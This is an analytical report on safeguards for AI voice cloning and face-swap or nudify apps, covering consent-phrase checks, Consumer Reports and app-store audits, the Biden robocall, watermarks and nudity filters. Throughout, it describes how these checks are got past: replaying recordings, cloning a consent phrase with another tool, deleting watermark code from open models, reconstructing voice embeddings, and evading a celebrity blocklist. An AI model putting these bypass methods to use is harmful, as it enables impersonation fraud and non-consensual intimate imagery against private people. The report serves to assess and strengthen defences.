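A voice cloning service can check for consent by asking the speaker to record themselves agreeing to the clone. It can then compare that recording with the one the customer wants to copy, and refuse to make the clone if the voices differ. Operators of image services, by contrast, rarely know whether the person in a photograph agreed to an edit.

### How a service clones a voice

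Many cloning systems have two parts. A speaker encoder turns a recording into a list of numbers, the speaker embedding, which describes the voice (its pitch, tone and rhythm) and largely ignores the words. A speech generator then combines the embedding with a text:

e = E(sample)

speech = G(text, e)

Developers train both parts on recordings of many people, so the generator can already pronounce the language and the sample only has to supply what is particular to one voice. *Instant Voice Cloning*, a guide from ElevenLabs, one of the best-known services, sets a minimum of ten seconds of audio and recommends one or two minutes. The company's "professional" clones need 30 minutes to three hours of audio, and training a model on it usually takes three to six hours.

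Embeddings can also help a service test whether two recordings come from the same person. A common measure for two embeddings a and b is cosine similarity, (a · b) / (|a||b|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Real embeddings often have hundreds of numbers, but if they had only two, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would score 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) would score 0. A service with a threshold of 0.8 would accept the first pair as one speaker and reject the second. A higher threshold rejects honest customers more often.

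A voice service makes each clone once and can then use it for any number of texts, so one consent check at the start covers all later audio. An image editor receives new pictures with every request and would have to check for consent from everyone in them each time.

### How strong each check is

The table ranks six checks by how well they protect a private person, starting with the strongest.

| Check | What it establishes | How someone gets past it |
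|---|---|---|
| Spoken consent phrase, matched to the sample | The speaker probably agreed | Generates the phrase with another cloning tool |
| Live recording | Someone used a microphone | Plays an old recording into it |
| Identity documents | Who the customer is | Uses somebody else's documents |
| Tracing of audio to accounts | Which account made a clip, afterwards | Opens the account under a false name |
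| Ticked box | The customer claims to have permission | Ticks it |
| Blocked list of public figures | The voice is not a listed one | Has no need to, if the target is unknown |

If the voice being cloned were a president's, the blocked list would move close to the top of the ranking. Identity documents and tracing don't establish consent, but they may deter a customer who expects the police to ask for records.

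The consent phrase works because it combines several tests. Speechify's *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent* describes how the company now does this for developers who build on its API:

1. The developer's software sends the speaker's name, and Speechify returns a phrase that expires quickly and works once.
2. The speaker reads the phrase aloud, and the developer sends in that recording with the voice sample.
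3. Speechify transcribes the recording and compares the words with the phrase it issued.
4. It compares the voice in the recording with the voice in the sample.
5. If both match, it makes the clone and keeps the recording as evidence.

An old interview fails at step 3 because the speaker never said that phrase, and a fraudster who reads the phrase in his own voice fails at step 4.

A cloned voice reading the phrase can pass both steps. The generator is designed to reproduce the qualities that the voice comparison measures, so better cloning makes the comparison easier to fool. Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025) presents the company's design for a "consent gate". It recommends accepting sound only from a microphone, but acknowledges that another speech generator could still produce the phrase. A service could add software that detects synthetic speech, but NBC Miami reported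 that such software often struggles to tell real voices from fake ones.

This weakness is less serious than it sounds, because somebody who can forge the consent phrase already has a working clone of the victim's voice and gains little from a second, except perhaps better quality. The check still keeps the service from supplying the first clone. How much fraud that prevents depends on whether the fraudster can get one from another tool.

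Strict checks also shut out some people with good reasons to clone a voice. A patient who can no longer speak may have old recordings but can't read out a new phrase. Speechify's *Voice cloning consent* says that permission relayed by someone else does not count. Honest customers can also fail because of a poor microphone. ElevenLabs' *What can I do if I failed to verify my Professional Voice* tells them to wait 24 hours or ask support staff for help. Staff could also handle the patient's case, but a service that makes exceptions needs staff who can recognise false claims.

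### The Consumer Reports assessment

In March 2025 the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports published the most useful comparison of these checks, *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, by its policy analyst Grace Gedye. The report covered Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. The researchers tried to clone a colleague's voice from existing audio, read the companies' privacy policies and sent them questions.

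| Company | Check on consent | Price of a clone | How the check could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | Ticked box or similar statement | $5 | Customer lies |
| Speechify | Ticked box or similar statement | Free | Customer lies |
| PlayHT | Ticked box or similar statement | Free | Customer lies |
| Lovo | Ticked box or similar statement | Free | Customer lies |
| Resemble AI | Live recording for the first clone | $1 | Customer plays a recording |
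| Descript | Spoken consent statement | Free | Customer clones the statement elsewhere |

Consumer Reports concluded that the first four companies had failed to take basic steps. NBC also counted Resemble AI, for a total of five services with easily bypassed safeguards. The researchers got past Resemble AI's check by playing their colleague's voice from a computer, but IT Brew (2025) reported that the result was not a "compelling" impersonation. So the check had some value even when it failed, presumably because playing a recording through a loudspeaker degrades the sample. Resemble AI told NBC that it had "robust safeguards" against impersonation.

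Descript had the best consent check but, like Speechify, Lovo and PlayHT, asked new customers for only a name and an email address. Descript might therefore have had trouble identifying anyone who forged a consent statement. Claburn, a journalist at *The Register*, also reports that PlayHT and Speechify suggested using their tools for pranks, which is hard to reconcile with asking users to tick a box confirming the speaker's permission.

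The test used one voice and six companies, and not every company answered the questions. A test this small is enough to show that an ordinary customer could make an unauthorised clone, but not to estimate how many customers do.

Consumer Reports recommended that companies require a unique spoken statement for each clone, vet customers through payment cards and other checks, add watermarks, and use filters to flag suspicious texts. Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* reports that it also suggested companies consider supervising the cloning themselves instead of selling a do-it-yourself tool. Consumer Reports petitioned the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, to finish a rule against impersonating individuals. Voice actors brought a class action against Lovo over cloned voices.

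### What Speechify and ElevenLabs have changed

At least two of the four companies that relied on a ticked box have since added safeguards. Speechify made the larger change. Until 2026, developers using its API could assert consent by sending a name and an email address. Speechify switched that option off for everyone on 23 September 2026. It normally gives developers twelve months' notice of such changes, but it shortened the period because it considered unchecked cloning a safety liability. Clones made under the old rules still work.

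The new rule covers the API. Speechify also sells its own cloning app, Speechify Studio, which students at UCLA's law school tested for the Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (27 July 2026). Studio showed customers a script to read aloud but accepted recordings of different words. Customers could also skip the script by uploading a file. The only other step was to tick a box with a space for a name. Studio charges for cloning, but the cloned voice also worked in Speechify's free text-to-speech product.

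Speechify also read out every script the students gave it from known scams, including a boss asking an employee to buy gift cards and a grandchild begging for bail money. Software could recognise the bail script fairly easily, but a radio dramatist might want to use the same words. A service could allow the script in a stock voice and block it in a cloned voice whose owner hasn't given verified consent, which would affect very few dramatists.

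The complaint was written to persuade attorneys general and the FTC to act, but anyone with a Studio account can repeat its tests. If Studio still works as it did in July, Speechify's strongest consent check is on its product for programmers, and its weakest is on the product for people who use only the interface.

ElevenLabs requires customers to verify their voices for professional clones. For instant clones, in November 2026 it still asked them only to confirm that they had the right and consent to clone the voice. A scammer with a short social media clip of somebody's son wouldn't have enough audio for a professional clone, so the stricter check mostly protects people with hours of public recordings, such as actors and podcasters, who are also the most likely to be on a blocked list.

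ElevenLabs' *Safety* page describes other measures that apply more widely, including vetting at sign-up, blocks on celebrity and other high-risk voices, and monitoring by software and staff. The company says it can trace any clip to the user who made it. Its election rules, described in *An update on our preparation for elections*, required customers who clone voices to provide payment details, so tracing should often lead to a name, unless the card was stolen.

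Resale makes the customer harder to identify. Jiekou AI's *ElevenLabs Instant Voice Cloning* explains how to use the ElevenLabs service through a reseller. Its sample request contains a name for the voice, links to audio files and some optional details, but no field for consent. The reply shows whether the voice needs verification, which gives ElevenLabs a way to hold back some clones. For the rest, ElevenLabs relies on a promise from a customer it may never have dealt with.

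### The Biden robocall, layer by layer

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, voters received automated calls that used a clone of President Biden's voice to tell them not to vote. The FCC, the American communications regulator, said the political consultant Steve Kramer was responsible. He hired Voice Broadcasting Corp., which used another firm, Life Corp., to send the calls through the telephone carrier Lingo Telecom.

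The calls that imitated Biden used a voice cloned with ElevenLabs, according to 404 Media's *ElevenLabs Block on Cloning Biden's Voice Easily Bypassed*. Requiring a spoken consent phrase would have prevented the clone, since Biden would have had to read it himself. A list of blocked voices might also have worked. ElevenLabs introduced one after the calls, but 404 Media got around it and cloned both Biden's and Taylor Swift's voices. ElevenLabs could also have checked the text, since a message in the president's voice telling people not to vote is highly suspicious.

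**The consultant**, Kramer, knew the most and could have prevented the calls by not ordering them. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, he admitted devising the scheme without telling his client, the rival candidate Dean Phillips. Safeguards at the other layers therefore needed to stop him. The two firms he used could have asked who had recorded the message and who owned the number it would appear to come from.

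**The carrier**, Lingo, could have stopped the calls without detecting the fake voice. The calls displayed the phone number of a local political operative who knew nothing about them. American carriers rate how confident they are that a caller has the right to use a number, and pass that rating to other carriers. Lingo gave these calls the highest rating, which made other carriers less likely to identify them as fraudulent (Nextgov, *Mastermind behind Biden AI robocalls fined $6M by FCC*, 2024). If Lingo had checked its customer, it could have refused the calls or given them a lower rating.

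Checking the caller's number would have worked just as well against a human impressionist. It would not stop a scammer who calls from his own phone or sends a voice message through a chat app. In those cases, the cloning service or the company carrying the message would have to act. Hany Farid, a specialist in digital forgeries at Berkeley, told IT Brew that videoconferencing companies should also take some responsibility.

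The FCC fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024. It had proposed a $2 million fine for Lingo, which settled for $1 million in August. Inside Global Tech (2024), a legal blog, notes that the case against Kramer rested on the Truth in Caller ID Act, a law about false caller information. Under that law, the calls were therefore illegal because of the borrowed number, not the cloned voice. New Hampshire also charged him with 13 felony counts of voter suppression and 13 misdemeanour counts of impersonating a candidate (The Record). A jury acquitted him in June 2025.

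The FCC penalized the consultant and the carrier, but not the company that could have refused to make the clone. In February 2024 the FCC also ruled that robocalls using cloned voices are illegal unless the person called has given prior consent or an exemption applies, according to Telecompetitor. The ruling protects people from unwanted calls, but it does not require callers to get permission from the person whose voice is cloned.

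More than two years later, the students testing Speechify Studio cloned Biden's voice from a speech and had it read the same message.

### Voice models that need no account

These checks don't affect someone who runs an open-weight voice model at home. Gedye acknowledged to *The Register* that open-source software complicates the case for regulating companies, but still thought it was worth making American companies do better.

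Some developers have decided not to release their models for this reason. Microsoft kept its VALL-E 2 system private because of the risk of impersonation, and OpenAI limited access to Voice Engine. In 2025, Microsoft published VibeVoice, an open-weight model that can generate long conversations between several speakers. It withdrew the code in September, saying that people had used the model in ways inconsistent with its stated purpose. Users of the forum Hacker News soon shared links to surviving copies. In August 2026, a version with about seven billion parameters was still available for download, with instructions, on the Hugging Face page *VibeVoice-7B-hf*. The withdrawal may have deterred only people who didn't know where to find a copy.

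Another option is to publish the speech generator without the speaker encoder, so that users get a few ready-made voices and no simple way to add others. A commenter in the same Hacker News thread pointed out that this is easy to undo. Someone with the generator can start from a random embedding and adjust it repeatedly until the output resembles recordings of the target. This takes some skill, so withholding the encoder should stop casual users until somebody shares the resulting embedding.

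Users who control the software can also remove a consent gate. A visitor can't skip the consent phrase on Hugging Face's own servers, but the company invites developers to copy and adapt the code, and they can leave the gate out.

The same applies to **audio watermarks**. In June 2026 ElevenLabs began adding SynthID, Google DeepMind's inaudible watermark, to its output (Sood, 2026, *As AI voices get harder to spot, ElevenLabs adopts Google's SynthID*). In the company's announcement, *Detecting audio generated by ElevenLabs with SynthID*, Fletcher says the watermark survives trimming, compression and changes of speed, and offers the public a free detector. ElevenLabs started with ordinary text-to-speech for free users and planned to extend the watermark to all its audio within weeks. Since cloning had required payment details, the first stage probably covered few clones.

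ElevenLabs adds its watermark on its own servers, where customers can't prevent it. In 2025, Resemble AI published Chatterbox, an open-weight cloning model whose code adds a watermark after generating the speech. Users can delete that step, as with Stable Diffusion 1.

Even a perfect watermark would come too late for many victims. In 2023, the lawyer Gary Schildhorn told a Senate panel that he had nearly wired money after a tearful call from someone he took to be his son (Axios, *AI voice-cloning scams*, 2025). He was saved when his real son rang. A parent in that position is not going to record the call and upload it to a detector. The telephone company could run a detector automatically, but this would mean analysing private conversations, and the detector would miss clones from models that don't watermark their output.

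### Which tools fraudsters use

There is very little evidence on whether fraudsters prefer hosted services or open-weight models. NBC found little research even on how often audio scams involve AI. Americans reported more than 850,000 impostor scams to the FTC in 2023, with losses of $2.7 billion, and Claburn presumes that voice cloning accounted for a small share. Losses rose to $3.5 billion in 2025, according to the Consumer Federation of America, but those figures include scams that didn't use a cloned voice.

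Surveys can't fill the gap, because most victims have no way to tell a clone from a human actor on a bad line, let alone identify the software. In a 2023 survey of 7,000 people by the security company McAfee, a quarter said they had experienced a voice-cloning scam or knew someone who had. McAfee also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells protection against fraud.

Known cases such as the Biden robocall overrepresent hosted services, because investigators can trace their clips more easily than clips made at home. In early 2025 a fraudster could get a clone from a hosted service for at most $5 without installing anything, and so had little reason to learn to run a model. If every hosted service required a verified phrase, some fraudsters would give up and others would switch to open-weight models, but nobody has measured how many would do each.

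Watermarks could help measure how often scam calls use cloned voices from these services. If police or phone companies collected recordings of scam calls and ran them through the public watermark detectors, they would learn what share came from services that mark their audio. The remaining recordings would be harder to interpret, since they could come from an open-weight model, an unmarked service or a human impersonator.

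## Safety filters in face-swap apps

A voice cloning service can confirm consent by asking the speaker to read out a phrase, but a face-swap app can't do the same when the people pictured aren't present, and they rarely are. Developers can still refuse every nude picture, but an audit of 155 apps, published in May 2026, found that most don't.

### How a face swap works

In the earlier example, the colleague's photo is the source and the nude picture of a stranger is the target.

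1. **Detect and align.** Software finds the face in each picture, cuts it out, and turns and scales it to a standard position. *Diff-ID* (2023), a paper on detecting deepfakes, describes resizing the cut-out to the size the generator accepts.
2. **Encode the identity.** A face-recognition network turns the source face s into a list of numbers, I(s), which describes whose face it is and largely ignores the lighting and expression. SimSwap, an influential method from 2020, takes these numbers from a network that somebody has already trained to recognise faces, as *Facke* (2022), a survey of face-swapping methods, explains.
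3. **Generate.** A second encoder, A, records the pose, expression and lighting of the target face t. The generator G combines the two into a new face, G(A(t), I(s)). *Deepfake Media Generation and Detection in the Generative AI Era* (2024) describes how developers typically train it. One part of the training score rewards a close match between the identity numbers of the new face and those of the source, usually measured by cosine similarity. Another part rewards keeping everything else as it was in the target.
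4. **Blend.** The software pastes the new face into the target picture with a mask M, which is 1 on the face and 0 elsewhere:

final picture = M × new face + (1 − M) × target picture

*h-Edit* (2025), a paper on image editing, uses a mask in this way to keep the original background.

In this design, the generator receives only cut-out faces, and the blending step copies the rest of the picture unchanged. The generator therefore gets the same kind of input whether a user puts a colleague's face on an astronaut or on a stranger's nude body. Filtering nudity out of its training data would not prevent the nude picture, because the generator never draws the body.

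Some newer tools redraw the whole scene, so training them not to produce nudity could help.

### Adding a nudity filter

The developer can run a nudity classifier on the target picture before the swap and on the finished picture afterwards. The classifier gives each picture a score, say from 0 to 1, and the app refuses any picture that scores above a threshold. These scores are invented, but they show what the choice of threshold involves:

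| Target picture | Score | Threshold 0.45 | Threshold 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nude in daylight | 0.97 | Refused | Refused |
| Marble statue | 0.62 | Refused | Refused |
| Nude in dim light | 0.55 | Refused | Allowed |
| Friend in a bikini | 0.50 | Refused | Allowed |
| Friend in a coat | 0.03 | Allowed | Allowed |

The lower threshold blocks both nudes but also two innocent pictures, while the higher one allows the bikini picture and the second nude. Researchers have no standard threshold either. *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (2024) used NudeNet, a popular detector, at 0.45 in some experiments and 0.6 in others, to match earlier studies. The list of body parts that counted as nudity also varied, and only some versions included buttocks.

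Classifiers make mistakes at any setting. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) reports that one detector missed 21 and 25 percent of the explicit details in two collections of images, and 12 percent in a set of simpler generated pictures. An app that refuses any picture in which it detects an exposed body part should miss a smaller share of whole pictures, since most nudes show several such parts. Classifiers can also flag safe pictures. In *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024), Riccio, Curto and colleagues ran three classifiers on artistic nudes that they regarded as safe, and found that the number flagged varied considerably between classifiers.

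False alarms matter less in a face-swap app than in most other software. A user who can't put a friend's face on Botticelli's Venus can pick another painting, so the developer can set a low threshold for blocking images.

A nudity filter can be small enough to run on a phone, so a developer could add one even to a face-swap app that processes pictures on the device. In *State-of-the-Art in Nudity Classification*, Akyon and Temizel (2023) found that several kinds of network classified nudity accurately, including MobileNetV3, which was designed for phones.

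Checking the finished picture adds little in a simple face swap, because the classifier has already examined the body. The check matters more when the app has other tools, such as ones that animate photographs or change clothes, because the result may contain nudity even if neither upload does. Of the 155 apps in the audit, 27 advertised the first kind of tool and 12 the second.

### Letting users choose only from templates

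A developer can also avoid judging users' target pictures by not accepting them. In a template-based app, the user uploads a face and chooses a scene from the developer's collection, such as a film still or a professional portrait. The developer can check every template once before adding it, and no classifier error can let a stranger's nude picture through. But users can't put a friend's face into their own holiday photo, which is part of the fun.

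Daffalla and colleagues found 50 apps that worked only with templates. None offered nude templates, but 22 offered sexually suggestive ones, in categories such as "hot girls", "bikini" and "AI kiss/hug". A woman whose colleague puts her face on one of these may still feel sexualised and humiliated. The developer chooses the templates, so how well a template-only design protects people depends on those choices.

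### The audit of 155 apps

Daffalla and colleagues searched Apple's and Google's app stores for "face swap", collected 420 apps and tested 155 of them. Of the other 265, 82 had no face-swap feature, 43 had disappeared from the stores and 38 didn't work properly. Most of the rest offered only templates, video swaps or live swaps, which the test did not cover.

The researchers tested each app by hand with four pairs of AI-generated pictures, each showing a clothed person and a nude body. There was one pair each for a light-skinned woman, a light-skinned man, a dark-skinned woman and a dark-skinned man. If an app gave a vague error message, the researchers tried again with clothed pictures and counted the error as a refusal if the second attempt worked. They spent $1,057 on subscriptions. They decided against paying sex workers for real photographs because people in financial need might feel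 pressured to agree and app developers might keep and misuse the pictures.

| Result | iOS apps | Android apps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe (allowed all four swaps) | 68 (80.0%) | 41 (58.6%) | 109 (70%) |
| Partly safe (allowed one to three) | 7 (8.2%) | 9 (12.9%) | 16 (10%) |
| Safe (refused all four) | 10 (11.8%) | 20 (28.6%) | 30 (19%) |
| Tested | 85 | 70 | 155 |

The paper has a few small errors that don't affect these results, such as dating the Grok scandal to December 2026 instead of 2025 and giving the number of Android apps collected as both 210 and 250.

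The "unsafe" verdicts are more reliable than the "safe" ones. If a filter catches 80 percent of nude pictures and its errors are independent, it has less than a 0.2 percent chance of letting all four through, so the 109 unsafe apps almost certainly had no working filter. But the same filter would block all four pictures 41 percent of the time, so an app with a mediocre filter could still be rated safe. The researchers also did not disguise the pictures, as a determined user might.

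Some of the unsafe apps warned users not to upload explicit material and then carried out the swap anyway. One iOS app blurred the genitals in the result, but Daffalla and colleagues counted it as unsafe because the body was still mostly nude.

#### The difference between the stores

The gap between iOS and Android is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.012). Daffalla and colleagues suggest that store policy may explain it. Google required apps with generative AI to block prohibited content, while Apple had no specific rule about what users could make with such apps.

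The figures fit this explanation but don't prove it. Different developers may publish in each store, and each store's search may favour different apps. Also, 27 Android apps but only 16 iOS apps disappeared before the researchers could test them. If Google removed some of those for being unsafe, the remaining Android apps would look safer because of enforcement, not because developers had followed the rule. Even with Google's rule, 41 of the 70 Android apps allowed every swap.

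In October 2026 Apple began requiring apps to prevent and remove non-consensual intimate images, including AI-generated ones, according to *Apple verschärft App-Store-Regeln gegen Nudify-Apps und KI-Deepfakes* (Rechsteiner, 2026). Repeating the audit would now be a better test of whether a written rule makes a difference. If it does, the share of unsafe iOS apps should fall towards the Android figure.

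#### Failures by skin tone

Of the 16 partly safe apps, eight failed only on pictures of people with dark skin, three failed only on pictures of people with light skin, and five failed on both. The dark-skinned man's picture got through eight apps, the dark-skinned woman's seven, the light-skinned man's six and the light-skinned woman's four.

Earlier research had found that nudity detectors perform differently by skin tone and sex, which is why Daffalla and colleagues varied both. Their numbers are too small to show whether skin tone made a difference. If it made none, a split of eight to three or wider would still occur about a fifth of the time. Each group was also represented by a single nude body, so a difference in pose or lighting could have produced the same pattern. The result is still a good reason for developers to test their filters on many skin tones before relying on them.

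#### What doesn't reveal an unsafe app

No app's store description mentioned undressing people or making nude images. Sixty-three of the apps suggested swapping faces with celebrities, and 45 suggested swapping with friends, family or other people the user knows. Neither suggestion was significantly associated with whether the app had a filter.

The terms of service were no more informative. Only 106 of the 155 apps had any, and 38 of those required the consent of the people pictured. Of the 109 unsafe apps, 36 prohibited sexually explicit content in their terms but produced it when the researchers requested it.

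The researchers also found no significant link between an app's popularity and its safety. The iOS result was close to the usual cut-off for significance (p is about 0.06), so a larger study might find one. Reface, the most popular app in both stores, had more than 100 million installs on Android alone, and both versions failed on the dark-skinned man.

A store or regulator therefore can't identify unsafe apps from their paperwork, and has to install them and test them with a nude picture. Daffalla and colleagues recommend that stores regularly test a sample of apps this way. They also want lawmakers to protect good-faith testers who use AI-generated nudes, because it is unclear whether such tests are legal.

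The developers are also hard to find. Only three of the 70 Android apps came from developers in the United States. India had the most, with 13, followed by China, with ten. Apple's store doesn't show where developers are based.

### Sites built to undress people

Face-swap apps can be used to make jokes or non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), whereas nudify sites exist to make nude images. Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues (2025) examined 20 nudify sites in July 2024 for *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*. They uploaded no photographs, to avoid giving the operators pictures of people, so their findings concern what the sites advertised.

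Nineteen of the 20 sites specialised in undressing women. Eighteen offered automated undressing, and nine would also place the person in a sexual scene. A picture cost an average of 31 cents at the cheapest paid level. One site was an exception and charged $20 for a picture made by a human "expert" using AI tools.

Ten of the 20 nudify sites said in their terms that users needed the consent of the person pictured, compared with a quarter of the face-swap apps, so a consent clause is very weak evidence of what a product is for. Seven of the ten also mentioned consent before a user made an image. None of the 20 checked whether the person had agreed, according to Gibson, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *The Tools and Tolls of AI Nudification*.

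A site that makes nude pictures could check that its customers upload only photos of themselves. Gibson and colleagues point to the adult industry, where some platforms collect identity documents, compare performers' faces with them and review every upload by hand. Doing the same would reduce customers' privacy, and the site would presumably lose most of its business.

One face-swap app in the audit used blurring as a safeguard. Eight sites used blurring or a large watermark to sell subscriptions, offering the obscured nude image for free and charging for a clean one.

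### Which developers a filter rule would reach

Requiring a nudity filter is a suitable rule for careless developers. The filter is inexpensive, and people who swap faces as a joke will hardly notice it. For the 36 developers whose terms ban explicit content but whose apps allow it, the filter would only enforce those terms.

Many of the unsafe apps could add a filter quickly. According to their privacy policies, at least 55 of the 109 process faces in the cloud, where the developer can install a filter that covers copies already on people's phones, without waiting for users to update. Removing an app from the store doesn't disable those copies. The Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (2026) found that removed apps still worked on the project's test phones.

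The same duty makes no sense for a nudify site, because a working filter would leave the operator with nothing to sell. The operator will ignore the rule, move elsewhere, or install a filter that catches nothing. Only a ban on the product, or a refusal of service by the companies that keep it running, would address the problem. Even closing a site may not take its model out of use, since five of the 20 sites in Gibson and colleagues' study rented their models to other sellers through an API.

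Some developers disguise deepfake apps as harmless tools. In November 2026, Gangwar reported in *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* that researchers had uncovered a network of more than 400 apps and websites that did this and revealed the deepfake feature after installation. A reviewer who tests such an app before approving it may see only the harmless part, so the store would have to test it again later from an ordinary user's account.

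Careless developers can be hard to tell from dishonest ones. One app in the audit, FaceAi, invited users to "put your face wherever your imagination dares", promised not to judge and said that all processing happened on the device. According to the paper's table, 61 of the 109 unsafe apps charged for face swaps, compared with nine of the 30 safe ones. Some developers of unsafe apps may be making money from abuse, but the audit has no information on why customers bought the apps.

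A regulator may only need to tell developers about the problem and test their apps again. A careless developer has little reason not to install the filter, and one who still hasn't installed it after a warning can no longer claim to have overlooked the problem.

### How much abuse the filters would prevent

The audit measured what the apps permit, not how often people use them to make NCII. Download counts are a poor measure of that use. The Tech Transparency Project counted 5.5 billion downloads of 135 "nudify apps", but it used that label for apps that its testers could use to undress women in images, and its searches included terms as general as "AI photo editor". Most of those downloads were presumably for other purposes.

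There is some evidence that people looking for nudify tools end up with dual-use ones. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) found face-swap and general editing tools recommended in articles and forums on how to undress people. It is unclear how many readers follow the advice. Developers who already have filters could help answer this by publishing how many swaps they refuse and how many accounts keep trying after a refusal.

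The audit also doesn't track what users do after a refusal. Some who acted on impulse may give up, but others can currently find another app quickly. If a user picked three of the tested iOS apps at random, there is about a 99 percent chance that at least one would allow all four swaps. If only one app in ten allowed them, the chance would fall to 27 percent, and the user would need to try ten apps on average, some of which charge for the feature. One developer's filter therefore achieves little by itself, but a rule that covered nearly all developers could make the search tedious and expensive.

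A user refused by a face-swap app can also use a nudify site outside the app stores. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted 181 such sites, with a combined total of more than 40 million unique visitors a month. Someone willing to use one doesn't need a face-swap app, or even a nude picture to start from. App filters are therefore likely to work best on people who already have the app and wouldn't look for a nudify site, and nobody knows how large that group is.

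## App stores, search, advertising and payments

A developer who won't install a filter still needs customers, and many customers come through app stores, search engines or advertisements. The companies that run these services can't stop a tool from generating a particular picture, but they can stop listing, advertising or serving the tool.

| Distributor | What it sees | What it can withdraw | What still works afterwards |
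|---|---|---|---|
| App store | The app, its description, purchases made through the store | The listing | Copies already on phones |
| Store search and advertising | The words people type and the apps they then install | Suggestions, results, paid placement | The listing, for anyone who finds it another way |
| Web search engine | Search words and matching pages | The link | The site, at its own address |
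| Social network | The advertisement, its buyer, the page it links to | The advertisement and the buyer's account | Advertisements from a new account |
| Card network or payment processor | The merchant and its payments | Card payments | Free images, other ways to pay |
| Sign-in service | Which sites use its login button | The button | Registration by email |
| Web host or delivery network | Its customer and the site's public pages | The service | The site, once it has moved |

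Any of these companies can act within hours or days. Finding out which apps and sites to act against usually takes longer.

### Three investigations of the app stores

The best evidence on the stores comes from *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores*, published in January 2026 by the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group. The group searched both stores for terms such as "nudify" and "undress" and tested dozens of the top results, plus dozens of apps from a list supplied by the broadcaster CNBC. Using only free features, it uploaded AI-generated pictures of clothed women and asked each app to undress them or to put a clothed woman's face on a nude body.

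The group found 55 such apps on Google Play and 47 on Apple's App Store. Since 38 were in both stores, there were 64 different apps. The group's later figure of "more than 100" refers to the 102 listings.

The Tech Transparency Project's *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps*, from April, sampled more systematically. Using new accounts, the researchers searched for "nudify", "undress", "deepfake", "deepnude", "adult AI", "face swap" and "AI NSFW", and tested the top ten results for each term, including paid placements. The searches returned 46 different apps from Apple, 18 of which could make nude or scantily clad images of women, and 49 from Google, 20 of which could do the same. A third investigation followed in October.

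| | January | April | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | Top results, plus CNBC's list | Top 10 for 7 terms | Top 15 for 14 terms, on accounts for a 13-year-old |
| Apps found | 47 Apple, 55 Google | 18 Apple, 20 Google | 135 in all |
| Estimated downloads | 705 million | 483 million | 5.5 billion |
| Estimated revenue | $117 million | $122 million | $3.9 billion |
| Removed soon afterwards | 27 or 28 Apple, 31 Google | 15 Apple, 7 Google | Some at each store |

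Gangwar's total of 38 apps for April is the sum of 18 and 20. It is unrelated to the 38 apps that were in both stores in January.

October's larger total doesn't show that the problem grew, because the researchers searched for more terms and tested more results for each. January's figures are minimum counts. April's 40 percent is a share of the results for suggestive search terms, not of photo apps in general. The group also counted apps that only put women in bikinis, and it counted some paid apps without testing them, based on the templates on their home screens.

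The revenue estimates, from the analytics firm AppMagic, cover everything customers paid for in these apps, including harmless features. Sherman (2026), in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*, treats the $3.9 billion as Apple and Google's own revenue. The stores take up to 30 percent of in-app purchases, so their share would be at most about $1.2 billion. Sherman also lists Grok among the nudify apps, although in April the Tech Transparency Project found that Grok's own phone app refused to undress women in uploaded photographs.

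### What happened after the removals

In January Apple told CNBC that it had removed 28 apps, while the Tech Transparency Project counted 27. Google first said it had suspended several apps, and a few hours later it had removed 31. Whichever Apple figure is right, each store removed just under 60 percent of the listings in question. The April removals can't be turned into percentages this way, because the stores' suggested searches had led the researchers to apps beyond the 18 and 20.

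Some developers fixed their apps instead. AI Dress Up, an app with more than ten million downloads, had detected nudity in a test picture but still offered a "tap to view" button. Its Polish developer said it had released a stricter Android version on 23 January, before the report came out, and needed more time for the iOS version.

In spring the researchers retested three apps from the January list that were available on Google Play (DreamFace, RemakeFace and Collart). All three had made nude images in January. In the retest none did, though each still produced an image of a woman in a bikini. Collart said it was checking requests with OpenAI's moderation software and running its own checks on finished pictures. For dual-use apps like these, the threat of removal may prevent more abuse than removal itself, because copies already installed keep working after an app is removed.

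There is less evidence on whether removed apps return under other names. The group didn't trace them, so the apps it found in April could be new, renamed or missed in January. Gangwar reports that in November, researchers traced the network of more than 400 disguised apps and websites to Chinese developers and a Hong Kong company, KeLing Technology. Apple removed 19 apps, according to AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (2026), but a developer with hundreds of listings can withstand that loss.

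### How Apple's and Google's rules differ

Google Play bans apps that "degrade or objectify people", including any that claim to undress them, even if the developer labels the app as a prank. It also bars sexually suggestive poses in which the person is nude or "minimally clothed".

Apple had no rule as specific until October 2026. It banned "overtly sexual or pornographic material" and anything "just plain creepy", so its reviewers had to decide whether an undressing app fit either description. Apple then added a ban on apps that generate "nonconsensual intimate imagery" and tightened its rule against hidden features. It announced the changes three days after the Tech Transparency Project asked it to comment on the October findings.

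Apple's new rule depends on consent, which a reviewer can't see in a picture. Google's rule on minimal clothing is easier to check, but developers dispute what it covers. The developer of Kindroid, a companion chatbot that refused to produce a topless picture but supplied one in a bikini, told the researchers that "swimwear is not sexual content under any standard definition". Google's clause about undressing targets what an app claims to do, and none of the 155 face-swap apps in the audit claimed to undress anyone, so Google has to rely on its separate rule for generative AI apps to cover them.

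### Search suggestions and paid placement

A store has less excuse for an advertisement than for a listing, because it sells and places the advertisement itself. In April, three of the seven Apple searches returned an advertisement for a nudify app as the first result. A search for "deepfake", for example, brought up FaceSwap Video by DuoFace, which put a clothed woman's face on a video of a topless woman. Apple's advertising rules forbid "adult-oriented themes or graphic content".

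Searches for "adult AI" and "AI NSFW" on Google Play each returned a row of sponsored apps. One of them, Magic AI, had a paid template called "AI remove clothes" that asked for a photo of a real person. Google's advertising rules prohibit synthetic content that contains nudity.

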